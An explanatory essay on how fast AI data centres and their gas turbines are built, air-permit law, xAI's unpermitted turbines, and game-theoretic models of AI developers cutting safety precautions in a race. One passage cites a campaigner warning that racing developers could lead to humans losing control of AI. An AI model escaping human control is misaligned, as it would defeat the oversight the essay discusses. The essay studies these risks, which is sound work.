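# Racing and corner-cutting in AI data centre construction, and what they say about AI safety

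## Why AI developers build in a hurry, and what air permits require

AI data centres are warehouse-like buildings full of computer chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Since 2024, AI developers and their contractors have built these sites very quickly, along with gas-fired power plants to supply them with electricity. In at least one case, the generators ran before any regulator had issued an air permit. Neighbours have often borne some of the harm.

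AI safety researchers are interested in how firms build data centres because the same firms decide how thoroughly to test a model, which safeguards to give it and when to release it. Firms make most of these decisions about model safety in private, whereas construction happens in the open. A firm that skips precautions on a building site because a rival is close behind might also skip them in its laboratory, but that inference is contested. Judging it takes some knowledge of why the firms hurry and what American law requires before they may build.

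### Why power sets the pace

More than 4,000 data centres already operate in the United States, and companies are building or planning nearly 3,000 more, according to Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues in *The Power Behind AI*, a report from the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group. Some cover over a million square feet. The industry states their size in megawatts (MW), the electric power a site can use, because floor area and chip counts are poor guides to what a data centre can do. One new chip can do the work of several old ones. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It has about 340 MW for its computing equipment, according to *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large sites. Its hardware is equivalent to about 276,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of roughly $12.9 billion. Newer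 campuses have a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more, and one gigawatt would supply 750,000 to a million homes.

Delay is expensive at this scale. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimated that a company renting out AI computing earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a 400 MW site six months early is worth a little over $2 billion in revenue. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) said that a developer selling access to its own models could take in $100 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $5 billion for the power plant. Both pieces come from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data to the industry and has no reason to understate the boom, and the larger figure looks like a best case. Even on the smaller figure, getting electricity sooner matters much more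 than getting it at a lower price.

Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers to take less care so they can move faster, because they benefit from being first or from not falling behind. Pandey and colleagues describe the market this way, with laboratories racing to open the first gigawatt site and "speed is the moat". But a firm with no rivals would also want its $2 billion sooner, so haste alone does not establish that developers are racing.

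A shortage of grid power holds the builders back. The public grid still supplies most American data centres (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, *US Grid Constraints*, 2026), but it cannot add capacity fast enough for the largest buyers. Grid operators must study every big new load or power plant in case it destabilises the system, and most new plants now wait about five years from requesting a connection to starting commercial operation. Speculative requests make the queue longer. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio held requests for 35 gigawatts, and 68% of them were made without control of any land. Pandey and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each developer files with several utilities because the others do, and everybody waits longer than they would if they coordinated.

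A developer that would rather build its own power plant faces another queue, this one for large gas turbines. The most efficient kind of plant, a combined-cycle plant, burns gas in one of these turbines and uses the hot exhaust to raise steam for a second turbine. GE Vernova, one of three companies that dominate the supply of large turbines, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The backlog would take nearly five years to clear even at 24 gigawatts a year, the rate the company has promised to reach. Manufacturers remember the crash that followed the turbine boom of 1997–2002 and have been slow to expand. Places in the queue now sell at a premium. Holbrook and colleagues cite one that sold for 16% above the fixed price, or 46% with all costs included.

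### Generators that arrive sooner

Many developers have turned to behind-the-meter power, which is electricity generated at or beside the data centre for its own use, without passing through the public grid. The meter sits where the site's wires join the grid's. Some of these plants run the site until the grid connection comes through, then stay on as backup. Others are meant to power the site permanently.

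The equipment is mostly smaller than anything a utility would choose for round-the-clock supply. An aeroderivative turbine is essentially a jet engine fixed to the ground. Smaller turbines fit on trucks, and developers can rent them. Piston engines work like a car's and produce up to 20 MW each. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. The delivery and installation times below come from Pandey and colleagues, except the post-2030 date, which comes from Holbrook and colleagues. The fuel and carbon figures are those Bird and colleagues used for their own estimates, except the fuel-cell figure, which comes from Pandey and colleagues.

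| Equipment | How soon | Fuel burned (Btu per kWh) | Greenhouse gases (tons per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | Turbine after 2030, then about two years to build | 7,614 | 0.43 |
| Rented truck-mounted turbines | Weeks, if any are free | 10,688 | 0.66 |
| New aeroderivative turbines | 18–36 months, then 2–4 weeks to install | 10,688 | 0.66 |
| Piston engines | 15–24 months; larger ones can take 10 months to install | 9,025 | 0.49 |
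| Fuel cells | Weeks to install | 6,000–7,000 | – |

A small turbine without the steam stage thus burns about 40% more gas for the same electricity. Smog-forming pollution depends more on a machine's pollution controls than on its type. Combustion produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. The usual control for NOx is selective catalytic reduction, a large box on the exhaust that takes time to fit. Many modern turbines also limit NOx by the way they mix and burn fuel, but that works only above roughly half load. The power draw of AI training swings widely and quickly, and Holbrook and colleagues warn that it can push a turbine below that level, where emissions jump.

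Fuel cells avoid most of this but cost around twice as much to buy, at $3,000–4,000 per kilowatt. Pandey and colleagues observe that the supplier that can promise a good timeline tends to win the order, regardless of most other specifications. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas describes a developer that ordered $1.25 billion of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator.

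### The air permit, step by step

A private power plant avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it still needs an air permit. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the main rules and the states usually issue the permits. For a large plant in an area that meets air quality standards, the permitting process is called Prevention of Significant Deterioration.

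Air permitting begins with an estimate of the plant's potential to emit, which is the most pollution it could release in a year at full permitted operation. An applicant therefore can't qualify as a small source just by promising to run the machines below capacity. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of 250 MW of generators with good pollution controls, emitting 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. Running for all 8,760 hours of the year, they would produce 2.19 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity and about 241 US tons of NOx.

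The applicant then compares that number with a threshold. A plant at or above the threshold is a major source and needs the stricter permit. For gas turbines without a steam stage, including those at xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, the threshold is 250 tons a year of any one pollutant, which the plant in the example would reach at about 259 MW. The threshold falls to 25 tons of NOx in Dallas and Houston, which fail the federal ozone standard. EPA also applies a lower threshold, 100 tons, to combined-cycle plants, even though they are more efficient.

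A developer can stay under the permit threshold by accepting an enforceable cap on hours or fuel. The applicant for Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, tried this in 2025. One of its two proposed plants could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, and the applicant asked for a cap of 248.90. State officials judged that a limit so close to the threshold could not be enforced in practice, and the applicant lowered its proposed cap to 245. The proposal drew about 7,155 public comments, and the state agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the applicant withdrew its plan for turbines and refiled with fuel cells, which would emit roughly 37 tons a year. Other developers have chosen fuel cells partly because the lighter permit saves time, so being in a hurry does not always lead developers to use dirtier equipment.

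Applicants for a major source must next model how its emissions would affect the surrounding air. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* describes two limits. The new emissions must not help push the area over the national health-based standard, and they must not raise pollution more than a fixed amount above the local baseline. The second limit keeps places with clean air from becoming as polluted as the standard allows. Applicants usually have to supply a year of monitoring data.

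The permitting authority also sets an emission limit, case by case, that reflects best available control technology (BACT). The statute defines BACT as the greatest reduction achievable for that plant, after taking account of energy, environmental and economic impacts. A plant that is a major source of one pollutant must also meet BACT for every other pollutant it emits in significant amounts. The limit is probably the most valuable part of the process for neighbours, because it governs the plant's emissions for as long as the plant runs.

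Then the public has at least 30 days to comment. Residents can challenge the modelling or argue for better controls while the design can still change. Congress requires the authority to decide within a year of a complete application, but no national data show how long decisions actually take. Pandey and colleagues estimate that air permits take a year or more even in fast states such as Texas. Rented turbines can start within weeks, so developers are tempted to run them before they have a permit.

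The developer may build only once it has the permit, but regulators have been loosening this requirement. EPA guidance from September 2025 lets developers put up the shell of a data centre early, but not the generators or their foundations, according to *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker. A proposal from EPA (2026) would also allow certain cement pads, wiring and piping, on the grounds that none of these pollute. Deceleration's *Data Centers Could Start Construction Before Receiving Air Permits* raises the objection that a half-built plant increases the pressure on officials to approve it.

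### Breaking a rule, stretching one, and lawfully imposing a cost

An externality is a harm that falls on people outside the decision, such as polluted air drifting over a neighbourhood. Corner-cutting is skipping or stretching a rule or an accepted precaution to save time or money. Imposing a harm that the law allows is not by itself corner-cutting, though critics of data centres often conflate the two. A fully permitted plant can emit hundreds of tons of NOx a year, and EPA points out that its major-source permit does not prevent an increase in emissions.

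Building a major source without a permit is illegal where the law requires one. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over the Southaven turbines, and its *Complaint* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $124,426 per day of violation. That is about 0.4% of the $30 million a day that a gigawatt of computing earns on the lower SemiAnalysis estimate. A court can also order a plant to stop, which would affect a developer much more than the fine.

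Some conduct is neither clearly illegal nor clearly lawful because it rests on a disputed reading of the rules. Portable engines that stay on a site for less than 12 months are exempt from the permit system for fixed plants. Mississippi treated xAI's trailer-mounted turbines as temporary and let them run without a permit. Holbrook and colleagues read the federal rules as exempting only piston engines, and the question is now before a federal court. There are similar disputes over permit thresholds. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) reports that a Texas permit caps NOx at 49.97 tons, just under the 50-ton threshold for a major source. Environmental groups allege that companies are splitting or trimming projects to stay under such thresholds.

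A clear breach would show a willingness to break binding law. Relying on a doubtful exemption shows how a firm behaves where the rule is vague. That may be closer to model safety, where much depends on a developer's safety framework, meaning its own published commitments on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Lawful harm to others mostly shows what the firm values and what the legislature was willing to permit.

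The rules are also changing. In January 2026 EPA finalized new NOx limits for gas turbines that were much weaker than its earlier proposal (Reilly 2026, *EPA scales back power plant standards amid AI push*). Harder quotes an environmental lawyer who says the agency is now preparing to treat some temporary turbines as mobile equipment. A practice that was arguably illegal in 2025 may be routine by 2027, so a firm should be judged by the rules in force when it acted.

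### What outsiders can see

Power plants are hard to hide, partly because air permits often list the exact turbine models. Thomas used hundreds of these documents, along with company filings and satellite photographs, to work out what developers were installing rather than what they had announced. At Southaven, aerial photographs from 31 October 2025 showed 18 turbines, and a thermal camera showed at least nine of them running. Emails between xAI's consultant and the state regulator, which the NAACP attached to its complaint, give the date each of those turbines arrived.

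The complaint is a citizen suit, in which private parties enforce an environmental law in the government's place. If a case like this goes forward, the plaintiffs can use discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, to obtain internal messages about why a company acted as it did.

Anyone with the same photographs can check this work, but the methods have limits. A thermal image can show that a turbine was hot at one moment, but not how many tons it emitted that year. Epoch AI infers computing capacity partly from cooling equipment. Its estimate for Colossus 1 dropped from 276,000 to 209,000 chip-equivalents in September 2025, when some chillers left the site, and went back up in November.

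Outsiders can examine far less of a developer's work on model safety. They can experiment on a model after its release and read the safety framework and whatever test results the developer publishes. They cannot watch the testing, or learn from a photograph how many weeks were scheduled for it, which results were not published, or whether employees objected to the release date. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders may not know it exists. Such facts come out when the company discloses them, an employee talks, or a court or regulator compels an answer.

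## The case that racing firms cut corners in building and in model safety

The argument that how a firm builds indicates how it treats model safety starts with the value of being early. If a few months are worth billions of dollars, a developer is under pressure to save time in every decision, from which turbine to rent to how many weeks to test a new model. Outsiders can observe construction sites, and they have seen developers give up precautions there to save time. xAI, for example, ran gas turbines at Southaven before it had an air permit. Outsiders can't observe the laboratory, but the same executives face the same pressure there, so the natural guess is that they also give up precautions on models. They may even take greater risks there, since a firm that takes chances in front of regulators, photographers and angry neighbours has less to fear in private.

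This reasoning has two versions. In the first, how a firm builds is evidence of its character, so a company that is careless with turbines will also be careless with models, and one that builds responsibly deserves more trust. In the second, how a firm builds is evidence of the pressure on the whole industry, so rivals should behave much alike, and one firm's carelessness with turbines is a reason to worry about all of them.

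Both versions appear in Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *xAI Brings the “Move Fast and Break Things” Mindset to Memphis* (2025), written after its author attended a public meeting in Memphis in April 2025 about an air permit for xAI. The article blames the company's haste on a Silicon Valley habit of prizing disruption for its own sake. Neither the local utility nor xAI's own plan to upgrade the grid connection could supply power quickly enough, so the company brought in about 18 mobile turbines without advanced pollution controls. Its project lead had spoken of a "maniacal sense of urgency". The author asks why a chatbot had to be created so fast, and observes that xAI had entered the market late and was trying to catch up.

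The author then turns from turbines to AI itself, warning that if developers keep moving fast and breaking things, the worst case could follow, including humans losing control of the technology, which the author considers unlikely but possible. The author adds that the pattern is not confined to xAI, and that technology companies treat any precaution as a threat to their survival or to national security. The article contains no evidence about how xAI tests its models or decides when to release them, so the link between the turbines and model safety rests entirely on a mindset that the author attributes to the company.

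Writers on AI risk usually start with model safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, states the general premise that competition reduces spending on safety wherever speed gives a decisive advantage, so that every company invests less in safety than it would like and none gains much ground on the others. This claim is about models and doesn't mention construction, and the reasons for believing it come mostly from economic theory.

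### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the outcome then depends only on that team's level of safety. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

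A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity between companies need not mean hatred. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which adapts the model to firms, suggests that a company might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because arriving first brings little advantage, or because a disaster would damage an economy it depends on.

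Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know these numbers, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes every precaution, its score is 0.8 − 1, or −0.2. The second team can beat that with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning this way is worth nearly 0.8 to the second team, while letting the leader win safely is worth only 0.5, so it cuts its precautions. The leader must then cut its own or lose, and the two keep undercutting each other.

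The teams stop cutting safety when the weaker one no longer gains by going lower. To beat a leader with safety *s*, the weaker team must drop to *s* − 0.2, which is also its expected payoff. Staying behind is worth 0.5 × *s*. The two payoffs are equal when *s* is 0.4, so the leader settles there and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, the weaker team gets nothing from a rival's success and will drop every precaution it has. The leader can then keep a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Against a weaker rival, with a capability of 0.3, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.5.

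The leading team here would choose complete safety if it had no rival. A developer could sincerely want to be careful and still end up at a safety level of 0.2, which is why people who believe in race dynamics put little weight on what executives say about their intentions.

What the teams know also matters. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, except that it lies between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5.

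If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions. In the two-team example with enmity at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and its rival chooses 0.3. The leader's chance of disaster is 50% when no team knows any capabilities, 60% when each knows only its own, and 80% when all capabilities are public.

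Those figures belong to one pair of teams. Applying the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to every possible draw of capabilities, again with a maximum of 1, gives these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
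| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than skimping on safety. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is the safest condition. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later study of states competing over dangerous military technology, qualifies this result. Rivals who learn about each other may discover that they are close and cut more precautions, or that they are far apart and cut fewer. AI developers can watch each other's data centres going up, so they are probably closer to the case where capabilities are public than to complete ignorance, although computing power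 is only one part of capability.

The model assumes that safety precautions slow developers down, so it can't be used as evidence that they do. The assumption is plainly right for construction, since pollution controls take time to fit and permits take longer. In AI development, it is right for some precautions, such as testing that delays a release, and doubtful for others. The model also assumes that whoever is even slightly ahead wins the whole race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide them. Several companies now sell competing AI systems, which suggests that the real race is less decisive than the one in the model, unless one company eventually develops something its rivals cannot match.

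### What another competitor does

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of arriving first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. A summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three authors work, adds the starting assumptions that firms see enormous value in being first and that a catastrophe is possible. A catastrophe would harm every firm, whichever of them caused it.

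In this model, each firm that joins the race leads the others to put a larger share of their resources into speed. The industry's total resources don't grow, so the increase comes out of safety. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that competition can "create incentives to cut corners on safety".

Once enough firms are racing, they keep going even though each expects to lose by it. An invented example shows how that can be rational. A firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 150 by winning. Four firms are already racing, with a 40% chance of catastrophe, so a fifth firm that stays out expects to lose 40. If it joins, the risk rises to 42%, but it gains a one-in-five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then about 25, which is still a loss but a smaller one than if it stayed out. This would explain why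 some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions to go faster, and why they might welcome rules that bind every firm.

One result is that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk only when many firms are racing. When there are few enough, it lowers the risk, because they can put resources into both speed and safety. A large new data centre is such a resource, so building one quickly is little evidence of danger by itself. The case for danger has to rest on the precautions the developer dropped while building it.

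Economists disagree about whether more rivals increase the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found nearly the opposite of what the joint paper found a year later. Players in Polborn's model choose how tightly to restrict a technology that might destroy them all. Looser restrictions make it more powerful but also more likely to cross an unknown threshold into catastrophe. When the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, the temptation to loosen restrictions is roughly proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*² for *N* players. This formula gives 0 for one player, 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. Two rivals are the worst case because, with more players, a small extra risk is less likely to change who wins.

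Polborn also finds that all players end up equally reckless, even if some care far more than others about survival. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the least cautious player, so anyone more cautious gives up a chance of winning without making the world safer, and has reason to relax. The player who most wants to win therefore determines how much restraint the whole group can sustain. Applied to AI, this is the extreme form of the inference based on pressure. One firm determined to cut corners would be enough to make the others do the same, and a firm's good character would hardly affect its behaviour.

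*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons to race. The first is that a head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning the market. The second is an externality: a catastrophe would ruin all the laboratories, but each considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. In Gan's example, three laboratories pass through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Removing only the contest for the market would lower the chance from 75% to 12%, while removing only the externality would lower it to 33%.

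Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, so they illustrate how the two forces combine and are not forecasts. Every laboratory in the example devotes the same 5% of its computing power to safety research whether it races or not. Racing raises the danger because a faster pace leaves fewer months for that research to produce results. A race could therefore be very dangerous even if no firm cut corners by skipping a test or breaking a promise.

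Gan also disagrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about how much a careful firm can achieve alone. UChicago Harris reports that if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down by less than the careful firm does, and they hardly respond if the firms start out even and one holds back only slightly. If Gan is right, a developer that held back in construction or model development would fall behind its rivals for little gain in safety, so developers are less likely to show restraint.

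### Effort goes where the rewards are

None of these models explains why a firm would behave worse where outsiders cannot see. The best support for that idea comes from an older economic theory of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured parts draws effort away from the others. The theory generalises a complaint made by opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, who argue that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests miss.

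Holmstrom and Milgrom give an example from construction. Homeowners hate delays, yet home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Suppose a builder will willingly work 40 hours a week for a flat fee and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The owner can ask for 25 hours on getting the job done and 15 on attention to detail. If the owner then adds a bonus for each day saved, only hours spent on speed earn extra, so the builder spends all 40 on speed. When the work is worthless without some care, the owner does better to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds even for a builder who is indifferent to financial risk. Bonuses for speed are common in commercial construction, and they think this is because commercial buyers can specify quality and check it.

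Investors and customers reward an AI developer much as the owner rewards the builder. They can see its release dates, revenue, public test scores and the megawatts it has switched on, but they can't easily tell whether it spent six weeks or six days checking a model for dangerous abilities. Developers should therefore put speed ahead of thorough checking. On a building site, an inspector can at least count turbines, and a court can impose fines or order a plant to stop. If builders skip precautions even then, AI developers should skip them more readily when speed is rewarded and nobody penalises a missing test. This is the best argument for "worse where unseen", and it extends a theory about employment contracts to firms in a market.

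The argument depends on several conditions that may not hold inside an AI company. The theory concerns what the person paying for the work can measure, not what the public can see. A chief executive can read every internal test result and could reward staff for thoroughness, even if the public never learns of it. The distortion comes from investors and customers outside the company, and it affects the laboratory only as far as executives pass it on.

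The argument also requires that speed and safety compete for the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the one that is measured helps both. Some safety work is probably like this, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both less dangerous and easier to sell. Testing for rare catastrophic misuse seems much less likely to attract customers. The theory therefore predicts that developers will look after the kinds of safety that customers notice and skimp on the rest.

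The imaginary builder was indifferent between speed and detail, so a small bonus was enough to make him favour speed. Researchers who chose safety work because they care about it would need a stronger incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only for the first. A company can follow that advice and protect its safety researchers by putting them in a separate team on fixed salaries. But whoever sets the release date is still responsible for both safety and speed, and has to weigh the team's findings against the disadvantages of waiting.

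Making safety measurable would address the problem more directly. Five AI developers (xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) and the chipmaker Nvidia took a step towards this on 29 September 2026, when they signed a White House accord. It commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Results from the model in Gan suggest that safety requirements would help less than they seem to, because laboratories would respond by racing harder. If every laboratory in the model had to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%.

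### What has to be true

Theory can show that the inference is coherent, but whether it is correct depends on facts about these firms. The first is that rivalry causes the haste, and not just the wish for early revenue. A slow regulator can also make an ordinary schedule look rushed. If the race is responsible, other developers under similar pressure should make similar choices. But if only xAI makes them, its owner's habits are the better explanation, and its turbines are weak evidence about other firms' models.

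To have cut corners, developers must also have given up a real precaution and saved time by doing so. Running a turbine without a permit counts if the law required one and waiting for it would have delayed the data centre. Lawful pollution doesn't count, even if it is heavy.

The argument also requires decisions about model safety to resemble decisions about construction. Smoke from a power plant harms people who live nearby and costs the developer almost nothing unless somebody sues. A model that fails badly might likewise harm strangers at little cost to the company, or it might drive away customers and lower the share price, which would give even a selfish firm reason to be careful. If contractors choose the turbines and a separate group decides when a model is safe to release, a lapse by the contractors is weaker evidence about that group.

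The argument holds only if competition has this effect in practice as well as in theory. It should be possible to check this in the records of other industries that have long sold products whose safety buyers cannot judge, by looking at whether firms with more rivals skimp on what customers don't see.

The most direct check is to examine how the developers handle model safety. If a firm's character leads it to cut corners in both areas, the firms that cut the most corners in building should also have the least thorough model testing and the weakest safety frameworks. If the cause is competitive pressure, safety commitments should weaken across the industry as competition intensifies, including at firms with clean building records.

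## The case that the record shows one firm or slow rules, not a race

Much of the evidence for corner-cutting in AI construction comes from xAI. A sceptic can accept all of it and still deny that competition was the cause. Perhaps xAI is just careless, or the rules were too slow for any builder to follow. Building fast may also have been worth the harm it did.

### One company's conduct

Andy Masley has spent over a year checking environmental charges against data centres, and he rejects most of them. He accepts that Elon Musk's data centres polluted the air of residential areas that were already heavily polluted, and calls this "the clearest case" of a data centre he would have wanted to stop. At the hundreds of other sites, he thinks the local harm is mostly what light industry ordinarily causes. In the interview *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he asks whether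 a few very bad cases would condemn any other industry, and says the important question is how often they occur. In *A history of the data center panic*, Masley calls AI risk "real and serious" and treats it as a separate subject.

The software developer Simon Willison also singles out xAI. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), he says Colossus 1 has a "particularly bad environmental record" and quotes Masley's advice: "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center."

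Both writers' judgement supports the argument that xAI's management, not competition, explains its conduct, though neither is arguing about race dynamics. xAI has since leased capacity to Anthropic, a direct rival, which seems motivated more by revenue than by fear of falling behind.

But Masley's list is a weak test of that argument, because he counts harm rather than skipped precautions. He challenges critics to show serious air pollution from data centres "following normal EPA rules", which leaves open how many follow them. A developer that ran turbines without a permit in an empty desert would not appear on his list. The conditions that tempted xAI are also spreading. Transformer's *Why the AI industry can't resist dirty on-site gas turbines* cites Thomas's count of nearly 50 gigawatts of planned data centres with behind-the-meter power, about a third of all announced projects, and predicts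 similar disputes across the country.

Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) goes further, saying Anthropic's air pollution footprint now exceeds xAI's. Climate Power is a campaign group, and its claim is about the amount of pollution, not whether Anthropic cut corners.

A single offender is also compatible with a race. In one version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, weaker teams take fewer precautions. xAI was a latecomer, so the race explanation and the one-firm explanation both predict that it would behave worst.

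### Rules made for slower industries

EPA itself says, on its resource page for data centre developers, that earlier requirements "stunted the development of data centers and AI facilities". The grid was also slow, after decades without a rise in demand. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, Musk has said that a new data centre could have taken up to two years, so his company looked for a vacant factory. An air permit alone can take a year. The company had Colossus 1 ready in 122 days, according to the law journal article *Musk Mucking Up Memphis*.

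Officials also told xAI it could go ahead. The county health department in Memphis said the turbines needed no permit, and Mississippi allowed portable ones for up to 12 months. William Jerome, an alderman in Southaven, told Scientific American that the turbines were unpermitted "but they're not illegal". On this view, a company that does what its regulator allows hasn't cut a corner, and anyone who dislikes the result should complain to the regulator.

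That defence is weaker than it sounds. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that the county's position contradicted a long-standing EPA policy, which the agency restated in January 2026. xAI also seems to have looked for exceptions. *I think it's like for like carnivals* quotes one of its engineers, who said the fastest way to build was to use a special exception for altering land temporarily, and guessed that it was meant for carnivals. That exception concerned land, not air, but the engineer's account suggests that xAI had a habit of stretching rules.

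A company can fit pollution controls even if its exemption is valid. Willison, in *"How come I can't breathe?"*, notes that the Memphis turbines lacked selective catalytic reduction, which would have cut NOx in the exhaust from 9 parts per million to 2. xAI planned to use the equipment only after it received its permits. Willison wanted to hear the justification for not installing it from the start, and slow permitting doesn't justify the delay.

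Permit delays don't fully explain xAI's use of temporary turbines at Southaven either. By July 2026, the company had a permit for 41 permanent turbines there and was building at least 27 of them, but its temporary fleet grew from 46 turbines in May to 69 in July. By then xAI was waiting for its own construction to finish, and it chose to add temporary turbines in the meantime.

Slow rules and race dynamics can both contribute to corner-cutting. Every developer faces long queues, so the queues can't alone explain why a particular company refuses to wait.

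### Washington speeds up the permits

Since 2025 the federal government has acted on the belief that the rules are the problem. Jackson Walker estimates that the September 2025 guidance on building shells could save months. In May 2026 EPA proposed letting builders do more work before they get a permit. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, called the change "commonsense permitting reform" that would still protect health, and the agency said the change would help make the United States "the AI capital of the world".

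Other changes remove protections as well as delay. In July, EPA (2026) issued guidance that power plants with no connection to the public grid fall outside the Acid Rain Program, which restricts sulphur dioxide and NOx. The agency has also proposed ending a federal requirement that states notify the public about permits for smaller pollution sources, as Daly (2026) reported in *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark*. States could then decide whether to take public comments. Rives (2026) reported in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* that EPA was already finalising that plan in late August.

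The change that would help xAI most would be for EPA to treat large on-site generators as mobile sources. EPA's air chief, Aaron Szabo, confirmed in March 2026 that the agency might do this, according to *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026). EPA had prepared for the change in its January turbine rule, while acknowledging concerns about air quality where many temporary turbines run together. An environmental coalition asked the agency to reconsider that rule. Headwaters Wire's *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards* (2026) reports that EPA refused in nearly all respects in December, so the rule stays in force.

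The Data Center Coalition, which represents most developers of AI infrastructure, told Harder that fast building and strong safeguards "are not mutually exclusive". Michael Gerrard, who founded a climate law centre at Columbia University, called the programme "a wholesale bypass of environmental law". The NRDC Action Fund's *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air* argues that the Clean Air Act forbids companies to build first and seek permission later.

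The case for reform is good where a rule delays work that harms nobody, such as pouring a cement pad, but poor where the time saved comes from telling neighbours less. If EPA has to write a new rule before it can treat turbines as mobile equipment, the old rules probably didn't plainly allow xAI to treat them that way.

The government's reasons for loosening rules also point to a race. Harder asked the White House whether its changes might increase pollution. A spokesperson didn't address the concern, and instead cited growth and cementing American dominance over China in AI. Officials who loosen rules to stay ahead of a rival country are under race pressure, even if the companies that benefit only want to open sooner.

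### Whether the haste was worth it

Masley argues from tax revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia has more data centre capacity than anywhere else in the world. Masley told his interviewer, Jon Bateman, that the county receives about $1.3 billion a year from data centres, roughly half its tax base, while they take up about 3% of its land. He reckons that this lowers residents' property taxes by a few thousand dollars a year. He also points out that a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and asks how much pollution would be reasonable for any other product with that many users.

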